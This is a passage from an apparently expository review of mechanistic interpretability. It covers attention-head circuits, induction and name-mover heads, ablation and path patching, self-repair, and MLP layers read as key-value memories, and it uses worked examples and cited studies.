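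A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copy, which agrees with what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the tables. The calculation also takes less compute than the size of the table suggests, because a head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, and the 64-by-64 matrix $W_V W_E W_U W_O$ has the same ones.

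Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but do not prove it for every token. Take an invented vocabulary of two tokens with

$$T_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix with columns (4, −2) and (3, −1) has eigenvalues 2 and 1, both positive. Yet attending to the second token changes the logits by the second column, so it lowers that token's own logit. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, so positive eigenvalues can only establish copying on average. What should count as copying is also unclear. In slightly larger models, some heads pick up gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb endings but doesn't repeat any particular token.

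### How an induction head works

A one-layer model cannot learn from its context that "Curie" follows "Marie", because the key at "Curie" depends only on that token and its position and so holds no information about the previous word. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads, which can learn such pairs from context, only in models with at least two attention layers.

After the first layer, the stream at position $i$ is $e_i + p_i$, the token's embedding plus whatever the first-layer heads wrote there. If $W$ is the QK circuit of a second-layer head, its score for position $j$ (without the division by $\sqrt{d}$) splits into four terms:

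$$(e_i + p_i)^{\top} W (e_j + p_j) = e_i^{\top} W e_j + p_i^{\top} W e_j + e_i^{\top} W p_j + p_i^{\top} W p_j$$

The first term compares the two tokens directly, as in a one-layer model. The second is Q-composition and the third is K-composition. The fourth has an earlier head's output on both the query and key sides.

An ordinary induction head depends mainly on K-composition. Suppose the text is "A B … A" and the model has to predict what follows the second A.

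1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at B attends one position back and writes $p_B = O e_A$, where $O$ is its OV circuit. The stream at B now holds information about both tokens.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second A computes its query from $e_A$. Its key at B includes $O e_A$, so the score for B contains the term $e_A^{\top} W O e_A$.
3. That term is large if the table $W_E^{\top} W O W_E$ has large entries on its diagonal, i.e. if each token matches itself. B then gets most of the attention because the token before it is the same as the current token.
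4. The induction head's OV circuit copies. It reads $e_B$ from the stream at B and raises the logit of B.

The following example uses invented numbers for the text "and Marie Curie met Marie". In it, the previous-token head works perfectly, and a match adds 6 to the attention score.

| Token | Previous token stored there | Score from the last "Marie" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | and | 0 | 0.002 |
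| Marie | and | 0 | 0.002 |
| Curie | Marie | 6 | 0.990 |
| met | Curie | 0 | 0.002 |
| Marie | met | 0 | 0.002 |

(The first token can attend only to itself, so the previous-token head stores "and" there.) The induction head attends to the position after "Marie" because the previous-token head has moved information about "Marie" there. A head that matched the current token directly would attend to "Marie" and copy it.

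None of the four steps depends on which tokens A and B are, so the mechanism should also work for pairs that never occurred in training. It can be checked in several ways from the weights alone. The previous-token head should prefer the position just before the current one, and both the matching table and the induction head's $T_{OV}$ should have strong diagonals. Finding out how much of a large model's ability to learn from its prompt depends on induction heads requires experiments on the running model.

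### Induction when the current token is hidden

The derivation assumes that the model's input includes the current token. In diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over several passes, that token is often masked. Every masked position has the same embedding, so $e_i$ contains no information about which earlier passage to look for, and K-composition alone cannot find the match. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small attention-only diffusion models to find out what they do instead.

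In their models, one first-layer head writes the left neighbour of each position into the residual stream, and another writes the right neighbour. Heads in the second layer then attend to a position with the same left or right neighbour as the mask. This requires the fourth term in the expansion above, with a first-layer head's output in both the query and the key. Catruna and Radoi split the attention scores of every induction head they selected in six models into these terms. The expected term contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, while every other term stayed below 2.4.

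The copying half was less exact than in the idealised example. For one representative head, attending to a token raised that token's logit above all others for only about one in five tokens in the vocabulary. That is still far above chance with some 50,000 tokens, and each model has four or five such heads.

The circuit works in both directions. On repeated sequences of random tokens, the two-layer diffusion models gained 4.13 nats (natural-log units of probability) from a source earlier in the text and 4.07 from a later one. When they could see only the four tokens to the left of the mask, they gained 2.23 nats, while a matching left-to-right model gained 3.46.

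To split the scores this way, Catruna and Radoi first had to account for normalisation. Its divisor depends on the whole stream vector, so no fixed matrix describes the path from one head to the next. Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their analysis. Catruna and Radoi replaced the divisor with a constant, folded the remaining operations into the neighbouring matrices and briefly retrained the models. The weights they read therefore come from modified versions of the original models. Perplexity for the two-layer models barely changed (from 117.5 to 117.2), but the gain from earlier sources fell from 4.13 to 3.67 nats.

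### Relations between words in larger models

MLP layers are a bigger obstacle because they are nonlinear and can't be multiplied through like attention heads with fixed patterns. In a model with dozens of layers, a token table describes what a head would do with raw embeddings, but the head receives vectors that many layers have altered.

The tables are still informative. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, introduced MAPS, which computes $T_{OV}$ for every head and compares it with lists of word pairs. The lists cover 20 relations, such as country to capital, adjective to comparative, and English to Spanish. A head's score for a relation is the fraction of pairs for which the second word is among the head's top outputs for the first. For example, the pair "France" and "Paris" counts if "Paris" is among the top outputs for "France".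 For most relations, "top" means the first 10 tokens, or the first 25 in the Llama 3.1 models, which have a larger vocabulary. Elhelo and Geva say that a head implements a relation if its score is at least 15%, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads.

To check these scores, they ran the model on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which tokens each head promoted at the last position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the scores and this behavior across heads was 0.85 for country to capital and 0.95 for copying names, but only 0.44 to 0.49 for matching products with companies and famous works with places. For mapping a word to its last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 once the head could attend to the rest of the prompt, so some heads seem to behave differently depending on context.

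In a second check, they removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation and tested the model on questions that require it. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Accuracy before | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Copying names | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
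| Noun to pronoun | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

Removing the capital heads did not hurt accuracy on unrelated control tasks (0.89 before, 0.90 after), so the damage was specific. But Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 heads at a time from this model, which means the experiment shows only that the high-scoring heads matter as a group. Some of them may contribute nothing.

Studies that start from one task tend to miss heads that the task doesn't use. MAPS recovered the known name-copying heads in GPT-2 small and found 25 more heads with similar functions. It can also start from a head instead of a relation. Elhelo and Geva took the 30 tokens whose embeddings the head's OV circuit stretches the most, listed the top outputs for each, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o found a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, including a head that maps each unit of time to a longer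 one (day to month, month to year). In 80% of the cases that human judges checked, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern.

MAPS analyzes only the OV circuit, so it can find a head that turns countries into capitals but can't determine when that head attends to a country. It also misses any function that pairs of single tokens cannot express, such as attending by position. GPT-4o described a pattern for only 20% to 60% of heads in the early and last layers. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early heads compute general-purpose features with no direct counterpart in the vocabulary.

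### Singular vectors

A list of relations can only turn up relations that are on it. Singular value decomposition, or SVD, divides a matrix into simple parts without such a list. It writes any matrix as

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

where the $u_k$ are directions at right angles to one another, the $v_k$ are too, and the singular values $\sigma_k$ give the strength of each pair. For a QK circuit, the attention score becomes a sum of terms $\sigma_k (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$. Each term is large when the attending position has a lot of one direction and the source has a lot of the paired one. The toy head from the first section has a single term, with $u = (0, 1)$, $v = (1, 0)$ and $\sigma = 2$. A real head with 64 dimensions has up to 64.

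In 2022, Millidge and Black proposed converting the singular vectors of OV circuits into lists of tokens and having a language model describe them. Elhelo and Geva object that this does not show which input leads to which output. A more basic problem is that SVD requires the singular vectors to be at right angles to each other, whereas a model in superposition stores features in overlapping directions. Whether singular vectors correspond to anything the model uses therefore has to be tested empirically. Learned decompositions of the weights can drop the right-angle requirement.

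A method called ACC++ provides some evidence that they often do. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) use it to trace why a head attends from one token to another in a particular prompt. ACC++ takes what each earlier head and MLP layer added to the residual stream at the attending position, projects it onto each singular direction of the head's QK circuit, and estimates how much each projection contributes to the share of attention. It then removes the largest contributions one at a time until the share falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the "signals" that caused the attention. The same procedure applies to the source position, and repeating it for each earlier head gives a circuit for the whole prompt.

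Most signals needed only one singular direction. Franco and colleagues also had a language model write a short description of each signal and a judge model test it. For 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B, the judge accepted the description significantly more often on texts that strongly activate the signal than on random texts. This is a fairly weak test, since a vague description could pass it.

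ACC++ also had to account for rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position. The score for two tokens then depends on how far apart they are, so no single matrix $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ describes the head. Franco and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, one can rotate the stream vectors instead and keep one matrix per head. A given singular vector then corresponds to a different direction in the original stream at each position.

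### One task, several circuits

The best result from ACC++ comes from a long-studied task in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". Earlier work mostly described one circuit for the task. Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to trace a separate circuit for every prompt and grouped the circuits by similarity.

In GPT-2 small, they fell into two groups according to the order of the names. The pattern is ABBA if the repeated name comes second in the opening clause, as above, and BABA if it comes first. Changing the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, wording mattered more than order.

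Head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 small moves the correct name to the output in both BABA and ABBA prompts, but it receives different signals in each. In a BABA prompt about Jack and Kelly, four earlier heads add a signal to "Kelly" that was automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head adds the same signal at the final word, "to", and the match makes head 9 attend to "Kelly". In an ABBA prompt, the correct name comes first, so this signal doesn't help and the head relies on more general signals about parallel and repeated structure.

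A MAPS-style reading would correctly classify this head as a name copier but would miss the difference, because the difference comes from what earlier heads write into the residual stream. ACC++ stops at MLP layers, so it can identify an MLP layer as the source of a signal but not what caused the layer to produce it.

### Choosing directions with data

An SVD of the QK circuit gives the directions with the strongest weights, whether or not real text ever uses them. Contrastive covariance, a method from Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, finds directions from queries and keys recorded while the model runs. The researcher chooses a feature, collects pairs in which query and key agree on it and pairs in which they disagree, and keeps everything else as equal as possible. The method then computes

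$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{agree}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{disagree}]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs. An SVD of $\Delta C$ gives the directions that carry the feature, and the number of substantial singular values gives its dimension.

For example, suppose queries and keys each have two entries, both +1 or −1, which stand for two independent features. The product of their first entries is always 1 when query and key agree on the first feature and −1 when they disagree. Every other product of a query entry and a key entry has the same average in both cases. So $\Delta C$ has a 2 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and its one nonzero singular value corresponds to the first feature.

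Lee and colleagues tested this on single attention heads trained with two known features. The method recovered the right number of dimensions for each feature as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When the two together needed more than the head had, the head stored them in superposition, and the method could no longer separate them properly.

Researchers studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, took up just one dimension. When the researchers swapped the parts of two keys that lay in this five-dimensional space, for example between a fruit's key and an animal's key, much of the attention, but not all, moved from the fruit to the animal. The heads must therefore also use features outside that space.

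Lee and colleagues found two mechanisms in heads that answer questions such as which box the jam is in. One uses the order in which items appeared and takes up two or three dimensions, while the other uses the item's identity and takes up nine or ten. Exchanging either part moved some attention to another box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Because attention scores are linear in the query, they could also divide each score into a part from order, a part from identity and an unexplained remainder. The main limitation is that someone has to think of the feature first.

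### Weights that connect unrelated features

Even with a good set of features, a large weight between two of them may serve no purpose. If the three overlapping directions in the first section's example stood for tokens, and the model also read its logits along them, each token would lower the logits of the other two by ½, even if the three were unrelated. Researchers call such connections interference weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard them as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining how a model works in general.

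*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looks for these weights in a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer. The model's direct path from input token to output logit shows why interference is hard to avoid. With 4,096 tokens, the table for this path has about 16.8 million entries, but the embedding and unembedding matrices that produce it contain only 2.1 million numbers, so the model can't set every entry independently.

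In this model, the token "IN" (as in "ACETYLCHOLINE") has its largest direct weight to "utions", and sorting the table by size would put this weight at the top. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect. It persists because other paths nearly always override it.

Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a network of sparsely active features trained to imitate the layer, and wrote out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. They then estimated each weight's effectiveness, or how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities. The weight from "IN" to "utions" scored about a thousand times lower than the most effective weights from the same token. The correct continuation, "E", rose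 to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often.

Removing the least effective 70% of all weights raised the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. A weight's size was a much worse guide to whether it could be removed, though size isn't always misleading. For example, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text pointed to the beginnings of Chinese characters.

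Large weights can also cancel each other out. One feature was active on newlines in code, but its largest positive inputs came from positions in the text. The attention heads contributed almost exactly opposite amounts, so the sum was nearly constant.

Effectiveness depends on which tokens and features occur together, and Turner and colleagues estimated it over about 537 million tokens of text. The tables come from the weights alone, but working out which entries matter required running the model. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights helped the model on average, if only slightly. At that rate, even this tiny transformer would have more than 100 million helpful connections left to read.

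## Switching heads off and swapping their outputs

Researchers test whether a particular prediction depends on a head by changing the head's output while the model runs and measuring the effect on the prediction. Neither the head's weights nor its attention pattern shows this dependence.

### What to put in the head's place

The simplest such test is zero ablation, which sets the head's output to zero. According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), Michel and colleagues introduced it for attention heads in 2019 and found that most of BERT's 144 heads contributed little to the tasks they tested.

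Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a head's output. Later layers were trained while the head was producing its usual output, and they may depend on the average of that output. Mean ablation therefore replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts, while resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on some other prompt.

The choice can change the answer a lot. In this invented example, a head writes 5 when the correct next word is "Mary" and 3 when it is "John". Later layers subtract 4 and other heads add 1. The result is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". When "Mary" is correct, it is 5 − 4 + 1 = 2.

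| Replacement for the head's output | Value | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −3 | −5 |
| Mean over both kinds of prompt | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Output from a "John" prompt | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Mean over "Mary" prompts only | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Zero ablation makes the head look five times as important as mean ablation does, because it also removes the constant 4 that later layers subtract. Resampling from a "John" prompt adds evidence for the wrong answer, which doubles the effect. The head seems to do nothing in the last row because mean ablation removes only the information that varies among the reference prompts.

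In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran into both problems when they studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Zero ablation gave noisy results. Averaging over ordinary task prompts would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, so they averaged over prompts with three unrelated names instead.

Removing any head can do some damage, so these experiments also need a control. For example, *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) compares removing the 2% of heads in each layer that most resemble induction heads with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

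### Patching activations and paths

Activation patching takes an activation from a run on one prompt and inserts it into a run on another. Researchers usually choose prompts that differ only in the detail they want to study, such as which name is repeated. Inserting an activation from the altered prompt into the original run tests whether the behaviour depends on that activation. Inserting the original activation into the altered run tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour.

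Patching a head also changes the input to every later head, so the measured effect combines the head's direct contribution with its effect through later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. It measures the effect that one head (the sender) has through a chosen receiver, which can be the final logits or the query, key or value input of a later head.

1. Run the model on both prompts and record every head's output.
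2. Run it on the original prompt again with every head frozen at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the altered prompt. Record the input that the receiver would get.
3. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. Routes through MLP layers stay open and count as direct.

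Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes 144 runs for every pair of prompts, and a model with 7 billion parameters can have over 1,000 heads. A gradient approximation, often known as attribution patching, makes this much cheaper. If $M(a)$ is the measured quantity as a function of a head's output $a$, then to first order

$$M(a_{\text{new}}) - M(a_{\text{orig}}) \approx (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{orig}}) \cdot \nabla_a M\,\big|_{a = a_{\text{orig}}}$$

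One backward pass gives the gradient for every head at once, so two forward passes and one backward pass replace all the separate runs.

The estimate is exact if $M$ is linear in $a$ and can be very poor where softmax has saturated. Suppose a later head splits its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is 4 higher, which gives it 98.2% of the attention. If patching lowers that difference by 6, the first token's share falls to 11.9%, a drop of 0.863. The gradient at the starting point is 0.0177, so the formula predicts a drop of 0.106. Researchers can use the approximation to pick candidates and then measure their effects by actually patching them.

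### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". On sentences of this kind, it gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, presumably because it counts any other word as a mistake.)

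A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues started from the logits and worked backwards, looking at each step for the heads that most affected the ones they had already found. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes, listed here roughly in the order in which the model uses them:

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
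|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first and record a similar signal |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At "to", read that signal from the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
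| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At "to", attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on the correct name. The researchers tested whether these heads copy names in general by applying each head's OV circuit to name tokens and checking which logits it raised. The name's logit was among the top five logits in over 95% of the samples, compared with under 20% for an average head.

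The S-inhibition heads put about half of their attention on the second "John". They pass on two signals to the name movers, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated these by patching in outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the first two names, for instance, reverses the position signal but leaves the repeated name the same. The results roughly fit

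$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Reversing only the position signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Reversing only the name signal lowered it to 1.77.

The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing that signal in their outputs had at least 88% of the effect of changing it in the S-inhibition heads, while changing the repeated name had less than 8% of that effect. The induction heads here point to an earlier position, although researchers had defined them by their role in copying.

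When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every attention head outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. But removing some combinations of heads, found through a search, affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference, so the account is incomplete. It also leaves out the MLP layers, even though removing every MLP layer after the first destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

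The circuit did correctly predict one kind of mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, it should make more mistakes when "Mary", the correct answer, is repeated too. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

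Later work supports the main connections. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) recovered three of them without patching, by tracing contributions backwards through a single run with the attention patterns and neuron activations held fixed. For each connection, the expected class of heads appeared in at least 95% of the traces. The method also attributed a large contribution to the model's first layer, but that contribution barely changed when they replaced the names with unrelated ones. A part can therefore contribute a lot to an output without doing anything specific to the task.

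Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model with one layer and two heads that perfectly solved a symbolic version of the task, for which GPT-2's circuit uses 26 heads. One head raises the logits of both names. The other raises the correct name's logit and lowers the incorrect name's, so the two heads' contributions to the incorrect name roughly cancel. Adhikari suggests that GPT-2's circuit is more complicated because the model has to do many other tasks. However, the small model was trained on all 60 possible sequences, built from six names in a fixed format, so it might have learned a solution that would not work on ordinary sentences.

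### One head across all text

The negative name movers seem to work against the task, since they lower the logit of the correct answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that they protect the model from being too confident when it is wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, head 7 of layer 10, on an open replica of GPT-2's training text. They found that it has one main function, which usually helps the model:

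1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love" again.
2. The head's query at "and" reflects that prediction, so the head attends back to "love".
3. Its OV circuit lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights support this account. For 95.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, a query made from the token's unembedding vector gives that token the highest attention score. For 84.7%, attending to the token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most.

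To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues built a restricted version of the head that can do nothing else. At each position, it keeps only what the head takes from the 5% of source tokens that earlier layers predict most strongly. From each of these it keeps only the part that lowers the token's own logit. The share explained is then

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

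where each $D$ is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. If removing the head moved them by 0.100 nats and restricting it moved them by 0.023, the account would explain 77% of the head's effect. The actual result was 76.9%, and it rose to 88.1% on the 1% of cases where removing the head mattered most.

This is an unusually complete explanation of a head in a natural language model. It covers only the head's direct effect on the logits, but that direct effect accounts for most of the head's effect on the loss. The explanation is weakest on where the head attends, because the restricted version selects source tokens using the model's running prediction and not the head's own weights. A version that used the queries instead explained less. McDougall and colleagues also can't predict exactly when or how strongly the head suppresses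 a word.

### Why removing a head can do so little

To check that they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads changed what they did, an effect researchers call self-repair.

McDougall and colleagues found two different causes. The negative heads suppress "Mary" because the name movers have already predicted it, so without the name movers they have much less to suppress. The backup heads normally attend less to a name once the name movers have copied it. Without the name movers, they attend to "Mary" more and copy it themselves. Invented numbers show how this can hide the loss of the name movers:

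| Contribution to the logit difference | Before | After removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3.0 | 0 |
| Negative heads | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Backup heads | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Everything else | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.2 |

The model loses a contribution of 3.0, but the total falls by only 0.3 because the other heads compensate for 2.7. The negative heads provide 1.1 of that compensation (about 41%). In the real model, their share was 39%, nearly all of it from copy suppression.

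MLP layers can also compensate for a removed head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the last MLP layer that normally lower the answer's score, but do so less after researchers remove a head. Normalisation can have a similar effect because it scales up the remaining contributions if the final vector becomes shorter.

It is less clear why models learn to do this. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so makes backups useful. Dropout can't fully explain copy suppression, since McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of it in Pythia models trained without dropout.

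Removing one head therefore measures how well the rest of the model performs without it, which can be very different from what the head normally contributes. Path patching to the logits avoids most of this problem because it freezes the later heads. It clearly identified the three name movers, even though removing them barely hurt performance once the other heads could adjust. Researchers can also remove whole groups of heads, but they have to know which heads belong together.

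### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of its prompt, such as working out a task from a few examples. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most of this ability in large models. They measured the ability as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which shows how much the model's predictions improve with more context.

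In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, and induction heads formed in the same short period. This could be a coincidence of timing, or both could depend on some other change, such as the model learning to combine heads across layers. To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include some of the previous token's key:

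$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. This change lets a head find what followed an earlier "Marie" without help from a previous-token head. It also made one-layer models improve with more context, which they otherwise hardly do, and made larger models improve earlier in training.

Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not do this for their largest models and described the evidence there as correlational. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that copy random sequences, as induction heads do, and also match words across languages or lines of the same type. This makes it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but a few examples can't show how much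 in-context learning these heads account for.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, such as giving a word's opposite. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its average. A head scores highly if this raises the probability of the correct answer.

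The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score had no heads in common. But the scores are related, since heads at the top of one list usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. Removing induction heads without accounting for this also removes some function-vector heads, and Yin and Steinhardt think earlier studies made this mistake.

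They therefore removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered it much more. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to count as in-context learning.

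The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on answers to prompts with examples, but selected induction heads by where they attend on random text. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this bias but probably doesn't remove it. Function-vector scores were also very low in Llama 2 7B, one of the two largest models.

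Induction heads may still be important earlier in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and accuracy on tasks with examples began to rise at around the same time. Function-vector heads appeared only after about 16,000 steps. Many of them had high induction scores earlier in training, but no induction head had started out as a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Testing this would require preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still developed, rather than removing heads from a finished model.

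### Heads that choose a source position

Retrieval heads find the passage that answers a question, which may be a single sentence in a long text, and bring its contents to the position where the model is writing its answer. An induction head does a simple version of this by matching identical tokens, but a retrieval head often has to match a question to a passage that uses different words.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found related heads in three newer models: Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They gave the model ten labelled tokens, added a vector representing a concept to the residual stream at one of them, and asked which one, if any, they had changed. The text itself did not show the change. The models named the correct position in 44% to 66% of the trials with an added vector, compared with 10% for guessing among the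 ten.

To find the responsible heads, they replaced each head's output at the last position with its output from a run without the added vector. Most replacements made almost no difference. In each model, the largest drops in accuracy came from one or two heads in a single layer, which they call router heads. When they forced these heads to attend to a different candidate, that candidate became the model's most common answer, though less reliably in Gemma.

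The router heads attended mainly to the token after the changed one. An earlier head may have copied the information forward by one position, as a previous-token head does for an induction head, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

Whether the model reported any change at all depended on other heads in earlier layers. Zou and colleagues used an optimisation to select 32 of these heads jointly, so they could find heads whose effects would be hard to see one at a time. Restoring these "gate" heads' outputs from the unchanged run made the model answer "none" more often, even when the router heads still carried the position. Supplying the router heads' outputs alone did not fully restore the reports.

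Zou and colleagues tested only the 300 concepts that each model had located most accurately in earlier trials, and tuned the strength of the added vector to maximise accuracy. The results therefore show that a few heads can control which position the model reports in this artificial task, but not that the same heads retrieve facts from long documents.

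## Tracing how a model recalls a fact

The prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" does not contain the answer, "German", so no attention head can copy it from earlier in the text. The model has to get it from its weights. Researchers divide such a prompt into a subject (Angela Merkel) and a relation (mother tongue), and call the missing answer the attribute. They want to know which weights supply the attribute and how it reaches the last position, where the model predicts the next token.

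### MLP layers as key-value memories

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, so they are an obvious place to look for facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading each layer as a memory with one entry per neuron. Leaving out constants, the layer's output is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \text{ReLU}(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

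where the key $k_i$ is the neuron's row of the first matrix and the value $v_i$ is its column of the second. (They are unrelated to the keys and values of an attention head.) The better the stream vector $x$ matches the key, the more of the value the neuron adds to the stream.

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes an idealised case that also applies to the Merkel prompt. An attention head first copies information about "Angela" to the position of "Merkel". Suppose the stream there now has strength 1 along both the "Angela" direction and the "Merkel" direction. Suppose also that a neuron adds these two strengths, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. The neuron then outputs 1 for Angela Merkel and 0 for any other Angela or Merkel. If its value vector has strength 3 along "speaks German" and 2 along "politician", the neuron adds both facts to the stream whenever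 the full name appears.

Real neurons are often harder to describe. Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, sampled ten neurons per layer and asked experts to look for patterns in the 25 pieces of text that activated each neuron most. The experts found at least one pattern for every neuron, and often several. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns concerned wording, such as text ending in "substitutes". In the higher layers, more concerned topics, such as television shows.

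To see what the values promote, the researchers multiplied each one by the unembedding matrix and compared its top token with the word that came next in the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers they matched up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above chance (0.0004%).

A single neuron also usually doesn't determine which tokens a layer promotes. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it. The key-value formula exactly describes what an MLP layer computes, but it doesn't imply that each fact has its own neuron.

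Beckmann points out that any matrix multiplication can be read as retrieving stored vectors or as combining inputs, with identical results, so the formula does not make the layer a memory in any stronger sense. He suggests using the word "recall" when one input feature supplies most of the total weight behind an output feature, but he has not tested this criterion on a trained model.

### Causal tracing

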